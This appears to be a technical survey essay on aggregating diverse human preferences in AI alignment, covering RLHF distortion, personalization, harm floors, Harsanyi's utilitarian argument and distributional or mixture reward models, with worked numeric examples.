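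Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch, not from RLHF itself. They analyze a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. For a representative range of penalty strengths, its distortion is roughly proportional to k · B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model's output. With no mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to k, as it does for Nash learning, though the constant may be larger.

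This result makes RLHF look much better than the earlier one did. A developer has no mismatch when collecting comparisons on the starting model's own answers, but may have a large one when reusing a dataset of other models' answers. But the basic limit remains, because the two towns still produce identical data.

### What more information about each person adds

To go below that limit, developers need to know more about each person than one anonymous choice. Training for individual preferences requires such data anyway, so collecting it could also improve the shared standard.

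Asking each person twice about the same pair isn't enough to tell the two towns above apart, because in both towns about 31 percent of people would pick A both times and the same share would pick B both times. Asking three times would be enough, if people judged afresh each time. In the first town, 23 percent would pick A three times and 19 percent would pick B three times, and in the second town the figures would be reversed.

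Two labels from the same person do reveal how widely preferences vary. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO for the way wide variation distorts the win rate. The correction is approximate, and it can't distinguish the two towns, because preferences vary equally widely in both. Shirali and colleagues tested it in a small simulation with 40 possible answers and three groups of users. Ordinary DPO favored answers in the middle, while the corrected version moved toward the answers on either side that had the highest average reward.

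They also found an exact method, for developers who can get a label from every type of user on every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one person picks A over B are e raised to the difference between that person's rewards for A and B. If everyone judges independently, the odds of a unanimous A against a unanimous B are the product of the individual odds, so the exponents add up:

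odds of unanimous A against unanimous B = e^(sum of everyone's reward differences).

Dividing the logarithm of these odds by the number of types gives the difference in average reward. Shirali and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with three simulated types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6 to 93.9 percent for reward models and from 67.4 to 71.7 percent for DPO.

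The drawback is that the method uses only pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the policy directly and finds the right average must discard the disagreements. As a practical alternative, they propose training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the averages to relabel the data, then training a single policy for everyone in the ordinary way.

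Other results seem to contradict the claim that one choice per person is too little. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that a single error-free comparison per person can be enough to find the answer with the highest average welfare. They describe each person by a list of weights on an answer's features, such as warmth and brevity, and assume that developers can ask about any trade-off between features. Averaging all the trade-offs a person would accept gives the direction of that person's weights. Pooling these averages across many people, who each answer only one question, gives the average weights. If 60 percent of people care only about warmth and 40 percent only about brevity, the method recovers weights of 0.6 for warmth and 0.4 for brevity.

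It works because every person's list of weights has the same overall length, which assumes that everyone cares equally in total. Even then, one comparison per person doesn't reveal how unequally an answer's benefits are distributed. If half the population wants exactly the opposite of the other half, every question splits evenly, whatever they disagree about. Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per person identify the whole spread of preferences in this model, as does a single question about whether the person *strongly* prefers one answer. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues obtained similar results for noisy choices. They also report that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that asking people to pick the best of three answers reveals essentially everything, given suitable assumptions about how preferences are structured.

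Developers could also record how long people take to choose. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard model from psychology in which evidence for one of two options builds up, with random fluctuations, until it crosses a threshold. The evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger. In the running example, the 55 would take more than twice as long as the 45 to choose between A and B, which indicates how little they care. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that estimates the strength of a person's preference from each choice and its timing. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many anonymous people converges on the true average, which brings distortion down to 1.

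They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They used anonymous data to try to recover the average of the preferences fitted separately to each person. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the method reached about 0.998 with response times, while the usual fit without them was already close, at 0.993 to 0.994. Choices between two long chatbot answers may be harder to time, because part of the delay is reading.

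### Is inconsistency a measure of how much people care?

Most of these results assume that everyone's choices are equally precise. The data can't confirm this, because a person's choice probabilities depend only on precision multiplied by the difference in value. Someone with a precision of 46 who values A 0.1 points above B picks A 99 percent of the time, and so does someone with a precision of 4.6 who values A one point above B.

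This could reverse the result in the running example. If the 55 were ten times as careful as the 45, A would get 55 percent of the choices instead of 34, even though nobody's values had changed. Pooled data would then give too much weight to what careful people want compared with what hurried or confused people want. The same could happen if one group knew the subject better and found the answers easier to tell apart.

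Response times don't fully solve this. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same threshold for deciding, which amounts to assuming equal precision, and they acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time. Their test on real choices has the same weakness because its target was an average of individual Bradley-Terry fits, in which a more consistent person gets larger weights and so counts for more.

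### Can we compare one person's gain with another's?

Even if we knew each person's preferences perfectly, we would still have to decide how to put them on a common scale. Suppose we divide all the values of the 45 by ten, so that they value the three answers at 0, 0.1 and 0.05. This doesn't change how they rank the answers or how strong each preference is relative to their other preferences. But A now averages 0.55 and B 0.54, so A becomes the best answer.

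Economists have long known that the choice of scale matters this much. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Echenique and colleagues cite 1977 work by d'Aspremont and Gevers, who showed that averaging becomes possible once we can compare strength of preference between people. Every method here makes such a comparison. Ge and colleagues give everyone weights of equal length, and Echenique and colleagues give everyone the same threshold. Both conventions are reasonable, but they don't measure how much people's lives improve.

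Distortion also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to everyone's value for every answer would not change any choices, but it would reduce the shortfall from choosing A in the running example from a factor of 1.72 to 1.25. The figure of 2.34 is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much worse off people are.

Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging people's rewards on the grounds that choices reveal only the differences between a person's rewards. Adding the same amount to all of one person's rewards fits the data equally well, but it can change the result of a rule that depends on absolute levels, such as helping whoever is worst off. It doesn't change the difference between two averages, because the added amounts cancel. A policymaker who cares about a minimum level of welfare for each person therefore needs information from outside the comparisons.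 Shirali and colleagues also consider how to combine people's rewards a social and policy question, and they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

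## When must a gain for a minority cost the majority?

A model that can tell the 55 people who like A best from the 45 who like B best can give each group its favorite, which they value at 1. Compared with giving everyone A, the majority winner, the 45 gain a point each and the 55 lose nothing. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't force a trade-off. A trade-off arises when everyone has to get the same answer and no remaining change to the model would help both groups.

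### When the model knows who is asking

The advantage of conditioning holds for any set of people and answers. Write u_i(y) for the value that person i places on answer y. The best average welfare a conditioned policy can reach is

average over people of [max over y of u_i(y)],

and the best that one answer for everyone can reach is

max over y of [average over people of u_i(y)].

Nobody values a shared answer more than their own favorite, so the first quantity is never smaller than the second. The two are equal only if one answer is best for everybody. In the running example, conditioning reaches 1.0, while giving everyone B reaches 0.945. A single policy can't close the gap by mixing answers at random, because the welfare of a mixture is an average of its parts' welfare.

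*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that choose between two ways of carrying out a task, and argues that the gain grows as users' preferences become more diverse. But diversity matters only if different users are better served by different choices. Suppose half the users prefer the first way 60 percent of the time and the other half prefer it 90 percent of the time. The first way is the better choice for both halves, so knowing which half a user belongs to doesn't improve the agent's choice.

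### How often the profile can be wrong

A conditioned policy can always match the best single policy by ignoring the profile, but it can do worse if it follows an inaccurate profile.

Suppose the model misreads a person's group with probability e and always gives the answer that suits the group it inferred. A misread member of the 55 gets B and loses 0.1. A misread member of the 45 gets A and loses a full point. Average welfare is then

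1 − e · (0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 1) = 1 − 0.505e.

This drops below 0.945 once e passes about 11 percent. Almost nine tenths of the loss comes from giving A to people who wanted B, so a well-designed model would give A only when it estimates at least a 91 percent chance that the person is one of the 55, and B otherwise. If its estimates are accurate, this rule never does worse on average than giving everyone B.

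The threshold is low because B is a good compromise. If the 55 valued B at only 0.1, the best single answer would be A, at 0.55, and conditioning would help at error rates up to about 48 percent. Personalization therefore helps most, and tolerates the most error, where no single answer suits most people reasonably well.

Errors are likely when developers know little about each person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compared training a separate policy for each user with sorting users into a few like-minded groups and training one policy per group. When feedback was sparse, the group policies produced higher social welfare than the individual ones, even when the feedback was also noisy. Pooling similar people gives each policy more data, though it ignores their remaining differences. This explanation should also apply to chatbots, although they differ from robots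 learning from feedback.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measures this loss as the gap between giving every member of a group their favorite answer and giving the whole group its best shared mix of answers. The guarantee for each group weakens as this gap widens. If the 55 and the 45 are separate groups, the gap is zero. If the groups are two age groups that each have the same 55 to 45 split, the gap is 0.055, so grouping by age does not reduce it.

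Limited model capacity could cause a different kind of loss. The argument for conditioning assumes that a model can learn both A and B without making either worse. If learning many profiles weakens a small model's general skills, everyone's answers may get worse, including the majority's.

### Decisions that reach other people

Some decisions can't vary with the person asking. If a hospital uses a model to help decide which patient receives a kidney, the patients can't all get the decision they prefer.

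Even a private answer can affect third parties. In the running example, each of the 55 gains only 0.1 from getting A instead of B. If giving one of them A does more than 0.1 of total harm to other people, perhaps because it helps the user mislead them, B is again the better answer to give everyone. *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations* (2026), an economics study, reaches a general version of this point for scarce treatments whose effects spread between people. The value of knowing more about a person depends on the direct benefit of treating them plus the spillovers to others, minus what the same treatment would have achieved elsewhere.

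### The Pareto frontier of a shared policy

When everyone has to get the same policy, we can plot each policy by how well it serves the two groups. Answer A is worth 1 to the group of 55 and 0 to the group of 45. B is worth 0.9 and 1, and C is worth 0 and 0.5. Policies that mix the three answers fill the triangle with these points as its corners.

A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no available policy makes one group better off without making the other worse off. Here the frontier is the edge of the triangle from A to B. Along that edge, the 45 can gain only if the 55 lose, but the 45 gain 1 point for every 0.1 that the 55 give up.

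If a policy lies inside the triangle, some other policy is better for both groups. At β = 1, pooled training produces a mixture of answers worth about 0.82 to the 55 and 0.61 to the 45. Always giving answer B raises these values to 0.9 and 1. So an experiment in which a pluralistic method helps both the majority and a minority may show only that the pooled model started inside the frontier.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that common training methods get stuck at points where two objectives conflict. Their own method allows a temporary loss on one objective when the others gain enough. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to be both helpful and harmless, and used a language model to judge the results. Their method scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, while a method that averages separately trained models scored 4.03 and 8.33. The averaged model's low helpfulness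 was therefore not necessary for its level of harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness are goals rather than groups of people, but trade-offs between groups have the same structure.

### Reducing a model to its impact

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, one can find the frontier for a real model from a short list of numbers, without knowing the effect of every parameter on every person.

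They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, each described by features such as warmth and brevity. For a choice z, let α_z be the difference between the two options' features. Person n has a fixed list of weights on the features, θ_n, so the first option is worth θ_n · α_z more to them than the second. If the model picks the first option with probability p_z, the person's welfare compared with a coin flip is the average over choices of

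(θ_n · α_z)(p_z − 1/2).

The weights are the same in every choice, so we can take them outside the average:

U_n = θ_n · ψ, where ψ = average over choices of (p_z − 1/2) α_z.

Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's impact, which measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. Suppose a model's impact is 0.2 for warmth and −0.1 for brevity. Compared with a coin flip, someone who gives warmth a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1 gains 0.5 points, while someone with weights of 1 and 4 loses 0.2.

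The model can choose with intermediate probabilities, so any point between two possible impacts is also possible, which means the set of possible impacts is convex. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of parameters can produce any impact inside this set and come arbitrarily close to its boundary. Finding the policy with the highest average welfare then becomes a linear program, which computers solve easily.

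### What a harm floor costs

The same framework can include harm floors, which set a minimum for how well the model must serve each person. For example, a model might face three equally common kinds of question, and on all three, 10 percent of people disagree with the other 90 percent. Getting its way rather than the majority's is worth 6 points to the minority on every kind of question. To the majority, getting its way is worth 1 point on the first kind, 2 on the second and 4 on the third.

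Without a floor, always siding with the majority gives the highest average welfare, since even on the first kind 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 6. Average welfare is then 0.75 points higher than under a coin flip, but the minority's welfare is 3 points lower. The table shows what happens as the developer raises the minority's floor.

| Floor for the minority | Best average welfare | Cost per point since the previous row |
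|---|---|---|
| −3 (no protection) | 0.75 | – |
| −1 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 0.50 |

The minority's first points take little from the majority because the developer can start by conceding the questions that the majority cares least about. Later points require concessions on questions it cares about more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As floors rise, the best achievable average never rises, and each equal increase in the floors lowers it by at least as much as the one before. This follows from convexity. A half-and-half mixture of the best policies for a low floor and a high floor satisfies the floor midway between them, so the best average at that middle floor is at least halfway between the other two.

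A floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In the example, a floor of 0 is equivalent to giving the minority a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1. At 0.3, a concession on the second kind of question breaks even. People who would be above their floor anyway get no extra weight.

Setting every floor at 0 also avoids part of the problem of comparing people's welfare, because whether someone does better than a coin flip doesn't depend on the scale we use for their welfare. The average that the developer maximizes above the floor still depends on that scale.

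Guaranteeing that everyone benefits may reduce welfare only slightly. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) simulated people who choose among six items with an algorithm's help. In the case with the largest loss, requiring that everyone benefit from the help lowered the highest achievable welfare from 0.989 to 0.954.

### Pooled training as a randomly chosen annotator

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary pooled training has the same impact as a lottery in which the model draws an annotator at random for each choice and does what that person would do. Such training isn't designed to reach any point on this frontier. The equivalence assumes that the model meets the same mix of choices in training and in use.

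The proof rests on the same balance as the Borda result. At the best fit, predicted shares match true shares on average, feature by feature. If μ_z is the share of annotators who pick the first option, then

ψ = average over choices of (μ_z − 1/2) α_z,

which is the impact of the lottery. Individual predictions can still be wrong, as they were for A against B in the running example.

In the example with three kinds of question, the lottery chooses the minority's answer 10 percent of the time on each kind. The majority ends up 0.93 points above a coin flip and the minority 2.4 points below. A policy that chooses the minority's answer on 70 percent of questions of the first kind, and never on the others, leaves the majority exactly as well off but puts the minority only 1.6 points below a coin flip. Pooled training doesn't achieve this improvement because it chooses the minority's answer at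 the same rate on every question, regardless of how much is at stake.

If annotators never make mistakes and all label the same mix of questions, the lottery is what voting theorists call a random dictatorship. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because a false report only matters when that person is drawn, and then it works against them. When choices are noisy, people can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel, because this shifts the recorded shares further in their favor.

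How often a model sides with a 10 percent minority depends on how strongly it is optimized. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model picks each option with the probability the fit assigns to it, as happens at β = 1 when the starting model favors neither option. The model then sides with the minority 10 percent of the time, as it would if it followed a random annotator. Stronger optimization leads to preference collapse, where the model almost always sides with the majority. At β = 0.1, for example, odds of 9 to 1 become about 3.5 billion to 1. Stopping training early delays this effect, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it can't fully remove the bias, because training is still moving the model toward a biased policy.

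Stronger optimization pushes the model's impacts on the two groups to a corner of the feasible set. In the example, the minority's welfare falls from −2.4 to −3 while the average rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Collapse can therefore raise the average, but it lowers it when the minority's stake outweighs the majority's, because the fitted scores then point to the wrong corner.

### The test on 2,387 annotators

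Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to people's choices between LLM responses in the Community Alignment dataset. They reduced each response to 15 interpretable features and fitted a separate set of weights for each of 2,387 annotators. These weights correctly predicted 74.5 percent of held-out choices. They then calculated how each person would fare under different rules.

Each of the three rules without a floor (maximizing average welfare, pooled training and a random dictatorship) left some people worse off than a coin flip would. The people harmed are those whose weights point away from the model's impact, so different rules may harm different people. Maximizing the average harms people whose strongest wishes run against the average profile. Pooled training lowers the average but leaves some of these people better off. Wojtowicz and colleagues plot the distributions but don't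 count how many people fall below zero.

Average welfare under the random dictatorship was 26 percent below the best average. Across four datasets, the loss was smaller where people agreed more. It was 16 percent for choices about kidney allocation, where the majority side averaged 83 percent of people, and 42 percent for trolley problems, where it averaged about 70 percent. But when choices were precise, welfare varied least from person to person under the random dictatorship. Pooled training ranked second, with much more variation, even though in theory the two rules coincide when annotators are perfectly consistent and all label the same mix of questions.

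With harm floors, no one did worse than their limit. Average welfare fell further as the floor approached zero, because of a few people whose floors constrained the model. When Wojtowicz and colleagues removed one of these people from the population, everyone else benefited, because the model could move back toward the best average. The pattern was similar when they allowed each person to lose at most 5 percent of their own best possible welfare.

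This suggests that meeting most people's floors takes almost nothing from the majority, while meeting a few people's floors takes a lot. It is less clear who those few are. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each annotator's data in half and used each half to estimate how much each person's presence affects the others, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Annotators averaged 57 comparisons, which is few for fitting 15 weights, so some of the unusual profiles behind the large losses may be partly noise. The features may also miss things that people care about, so someone could score above the floor and still be badly served.

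### Harsanyi's case for averaging

So far, average welfare has been the goal and floors have been exceptions to it. The best-known argument for that goal comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It has three premises. The first is that what is good for each person under risk follows expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. The second is that what is better overall follows the same theory. The third is a Pareto principle for gambles, under which two gambles that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, and a gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody is better overall.

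Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why these premises lead to addition. Imagine two gambles for Ann and Bob. In one, a coin decides whether both of them get something they want or neither does. In the other, the coin decides which of the two gets it. Ann has a 50 percent chance either way, and so does Bob, so the gambles are equally good overall. If neither getting anything counts as zero, then

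½ · V(both) = ½ · V(only Ann) + ½ · V(only Bob),

and the value of both getting what they want is the sum of the separate values. The rest of the proof shows that each separate value is proportional to that person's own utility. Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

The theorem doesn't require equal weights. To justify them, Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the society. In the running example, this observer expects 0.945 from B and 0.55 from A, which are the averages. The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing who they would be, but concluded that they would make the worst-off position as good as possible, a rule called maximin. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi addresses the same question with standard decision theory.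 Averaging and maximin both select B in the running example. They give different results in the example with three kinds of question, where averaging leaves the majority at 1.17 and the minority at −3, while maximin gives everyone 0.375.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximizing a weighted sum of fitted preferences. The theorem supports this only loosely, because Harsanyi's utilities reflect which gambles are good for a person, whereas a reward model's scores reflect how consistently people choose. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that even utilities based on gambles might not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to adopt the one it provided. That defense doesn't extend to a reward model's scores, which depend on how careful or hurried the annotators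 were.

### The egalitarian reply

Egalitarians can reject the step that treats Ann and Bob's gambles as equally good. Each person has the same chances in both gambles, but in one the coin flip always gives Ann and Bob the same outcome, while in the other it always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who cares about equality of outcomes will prefer the first.

The drawback is giving up the Pareto principle for gambles, and *Assessing risky social situations* points out that a common way of doing so goes too far, because it can override everyone's interests even when nobody could end up worse off than anyone else. This rule adds up a function of each person's welfare that flattens as welfare rises, such as the square root. Suppose everyone will share the same fate, either 13 points of welfare for certain or a coin flip between 25 and 4. The gamble averages 14.5 and is better for every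 person, but its expected square root is 3.5, against about 3.6 for the certain 13, so the rule rejects it.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection, about fair chances. Segal, in *randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, illustrates it with one kidney and two patients who would benefit equally. Giving the kidney to either patient produces the same total benefit as flipping a coin, yet the coin flip seems fairer. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, changed Harsanyi's premises to account for this concern. On their view, a shared policy that sometimes follows the minority could have a merit that average welfare leaves out.

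Prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, without valuing equality itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a case in which a parent must choose where to live with a healthy child and a sick one. Moving to the suburb gives the healthy child 25 points of welfare and the sick child 9, while moving to the city gives them 20 and 10. The suburb has the higher total, but the city is better for the sick child, who is worse off. Which move prioritarians favor depends on how much priority they give that child. Adding up the square roots or logarithms of the children's welfare still favors the suburb. Adding up −1/w, where w is each child's welfare, gives the sick child more priority and narrowly favors the city. Maximin favors the city however much the healthy child would lose, as long as the sick child remains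 the worse off.

Maximin also requires comparing how well off different people are, as Harsanyi notes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), and preference comparisons don't reveal that. A harm floor measured from a coin flip avoids this comparison, and therefore falls short of what Rawls or a prioritarian would want. It keeps the model from making anyone worse off than chance would, but gives no extra help to people who were already badly off.

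## What happens when a model learns the spread of preferences instead of the average?

A model can learn how opinions divide without dividing its answers in the same way. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer answer X to answer Y. A model that has learned this split can still give everyone X. It can also answer at random, giving X 70 percent of the time and Y 30 percent, so that its answers match the population's split. Both policies use the same knowledge, but on average the second gives fewer people the answer they prefer.

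### What matching costs

A model that always gives X agrees with a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time. One that matches the split agrees only when both happen to choose X or both happen to choose Y. That happens 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent of the time. If the majority's share is p, the loss from matching is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1).

The first factor is the share of answers that matching switches from the majority's choice to the minority's. The second is the drop in agreement on each switched answer, since a random person agrees with it with probability 1 − p instead of p.

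If 70 percent of people prefer answer X and 30 percent prefer Y, many tests use the majority's label and count X as right and Y as wrong. A model that always answers X then scores 100 percent, while a model that matches the spread of preferences by answering X 70 percent of the time scores 70 percent.

| People who prefer X | Agreement with a random person if the model always gives X | Agreement if it matches the split | Loss | Loss on a majority-label test |
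|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50.5% | 4.5 points | 45 points |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 12 points | 30 points |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points | 25 points |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 8 points | 10 points |

When a question has two possible answers, a model that matches the spread of preferences agrees with real people at most 12.5 points less often than one that always gives the majority answer. This loss shrinks to zero as the split approaches even. On a test scored against the majority label, the loss instead grows toward 50 points. The test therefore penalizes matching most on the questions where people are most divided and the majority label is least representative.

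All of this loss comes from sampling. Knowing the shares can't reduce agreement, because a model that knows them can always give the most common answer. Knowing them also helps on tests that score predicted probabilities. One such test squares the difference between the predicted chance that a person picks X and the person's actual choice, counted as 1 for X and 0 otherwise. If 70 percent of people pick X, predicting 70 percent gives an average error of 0.21, while predicting 100 percent gives 0.30.

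That is the ideal case, but a real model has limited data and capacity, so fitting the whole spread of preferences could make it worse at identifying the majority's choice. Whether it does is an empirical question.

### A range of scores for each answer

An ordinary reward model already records a 70 to 30 split between two answers as a gap of 0.85 points in their scores. But a single score can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half hate. To fix this, Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda result for reward models, also proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores.

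The range represents "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. The range need not narrow with more data, because it doesn't represent uncertainty from a shortage of data.

In one version, the reward model gives each answer a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To predict a choice, it compares a random draw from A's curve with a random draw from B's:

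P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. As in ordinary training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. The other version uses a fixed set of evenly spaced scores and learns a probability for each one. The chance that A wins is then the total probability of all score pairs in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

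These curves can fit the vote shares in the example of 55 and 45 people. Suppose A has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 10, while B and C have means of 0 and −0.1 and standard deviations of 0.02. The model then predicts that A beats each rival 55 percent of the time and that B almost always beats C. Ranking by these means puts A, the majority winner, first, whereas ordinary training put B first.

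When the bell curves fit the vote shares, ranking answers by their means agrees with every majority vote, because an answer's predicted chance of beating a rival is above 50 percent exactly when its mean is higher. Learning the spread can therefore bring a reward model closer to the majority than pooled training does, unless majorities form a cycle.

To avoid divisive answers, a developer can also rank each answer by a low percentile of its curve instead of the mean. At the 1st percentile, A scores about −22 and falls to last place, and the compromise B comes first.

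Siththaranjan and colleagues tried both kinds of ranking on a dataset of chatbot comparisons. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The reward model's input didn't include which goal applied to each pair, so the goal was hidden context. To measure its effect, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. For the bell-curve version, the text explained 89 percent with only the helpfulness data, 77 percent with only the harmlessness data and 53 percent with both, so the method detected the conflict without labels.

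They then measured how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which response was more helpful, and how often it preferred a harmful response when the prompt was a "jailbreak", one designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. All the models below learned from the combined data.

| Reward model | Agreement on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 25.1% |
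| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 1st percentile | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Score bins, ranked by mean | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Score bins, ranked by 1st percentile | 66.2% | 13.4% |

Learning the spread made almost no difference to agreement on helpfulness when scores were represented as bell curves, and lowered it by two points when they were sorted into bins. It reduced jailbreaks only when the developers also changed how they ranked the answers. The experiment compared reward models, not chatbots trained on them, so it didn't measure a win rate. The conflicting preferences also came from two sets of instructions, and that kind of conflict may be easier to detect than differences between people who follow the same instructions.

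### Mixtures of reward models

Distributional preference learning draws the scores of A and B independently, so it loses track of which opinions go together. It can represent that A is divisive, but not that the people who rank A last are the same people who rank B first. A mixture of reward models keeps this information by giving each of several hidden groups its own scores:

P(A over B) = sum over groups k of w_k · σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)),

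where w_k is the weight of group k. Two groups, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, are enough for the running example. If the scores within each group are far enough apart, the mixture reproduces all three vote shares.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained such a mixture on ordinary comparisons with no record of who made them. A small network called a router sets the weights for each prompt, so different groups can matter more for different topics. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices, with an added term that penalizes putting all the weight on one group.

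Their case for mixtures rests on a theorem about the error of a single reward model when the population consists of K groups. For one pair of answers, let p_k be the chance that a member of group k prefers the first, and let ρ be the smallest group's share of the population. Compared with a predictor that knows each person's group, a single model has an extra loss of at least

2 · ρ · K · (variance of p_1, …, p_K).

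The proof starts with the extra loss, which is the average KL divergence between each group's true chance and the model's prediction. Each divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two. For any single prediction, the average of these squared differences is at least the variance of the groups' chances.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one prefers the first answer 90 percent of the time while the other prefers it 50 percent of the time. The variance between the groups is 0.04, so the extra loss from making a single prediction for both is at least 0.08. The best single prediction is 70 percent, and its actual extra loss is about 0.10. Shen and colleagues average each group's chance of preferring the first answer over many pairs before taking the variance. This weakens the bound because opposite disagreements on different pairs can cancel out.

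They present this error as a limitation of the single Bradley-Terry model. But the proof relies only on the model making the same prediction for every group, which a mixture also does if it doesn't know who is asking. In the example, the mixture predicts 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50, or 70 percent, and has the same error. Removing that error requires information about the person. A mixture's advantage over a single model is that it can fit vote shares across several answers that one score per answer can't.

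In MiCRo's second stage, a router receives a description of what the user wants, such as scientific rigor or humor, along with 50 example comparisons for each criterion. It learns to give more weight to the reward models that predicted those choices well. On a test with nine criteria, accuracy rose from 65.9 percent for a single reward model to 82.2 percent. The single model had learned nothing about the criteria, and on scientific rigor it was right only 33 percent of the time, which is below chance. On a second test with five criteria, accuracy rose from 76.3 to 78.3 percent.

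Shen and colleagues also measured the effect on RewardBench, a common benchmark, using a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 87.4 to 88.7 percent. The gains came from difficult chat comparisons (69.3 to 75.4 percent) and reasoning (91.9 to 93.2 percent). Safety barely changed, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 96.9 to 95.0 percent. This is a small convergence on average, with a loss in one category. However, the "groups" in the training data came mostly from different criteria for judging an answer, such as correctness and length, so the result is little evidence about mixing the values of different people.

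*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of hidden groups as competing objectives and searches for policies on the Pareto frontier. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead conditions the reward model on a learned vector for each user.

### Ensembles that reproduce the vote

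Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also use several reward models, but each one casts a whole vote for the answer it scores higher. The ensemble's predicted share for an answer is the total weight of the models that vote for it. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (predicted share − true share)² ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. If 70 percent of people prefer X to Y, models with a total weight of 0.7 should score X higher.

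A small ensemble of reward models can closely match the spread of preferences in a population of any size. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and weight their preferences equally. As in an opinion poll, the expected squared error on a pair with a true share of p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since the average error across draws is no larger than this, at least one draw must do as well. Twenty-five reward models are therefore enough for an ε of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points.

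The argument shows that a good ensemble exists, but developers can't use it to find one because they never see anyone's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. This means that no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They also prove that developers can remove reward models whose disagreement with the population is far greater than necessary and still keep the ensemble nearly calibrated. However, the bounds are loose, so they guarantee little where people disagree a lot.

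In practice, the method builds the ensemble one reward model at a time. It needs several votes on each pair but no record of who cast them. The first model learns to predict the vote shares. The next learns to predict the remaining errors, and the method then resets the weights of all the models to fit the shares as closely as possible. Suppose people prefer X to Y by 70 to 30 and the first model votes for X. The ensemble then predicts 100 percent for X, which is 30 points too high. The second model learns to correct this by voting for Y, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 remove the error.

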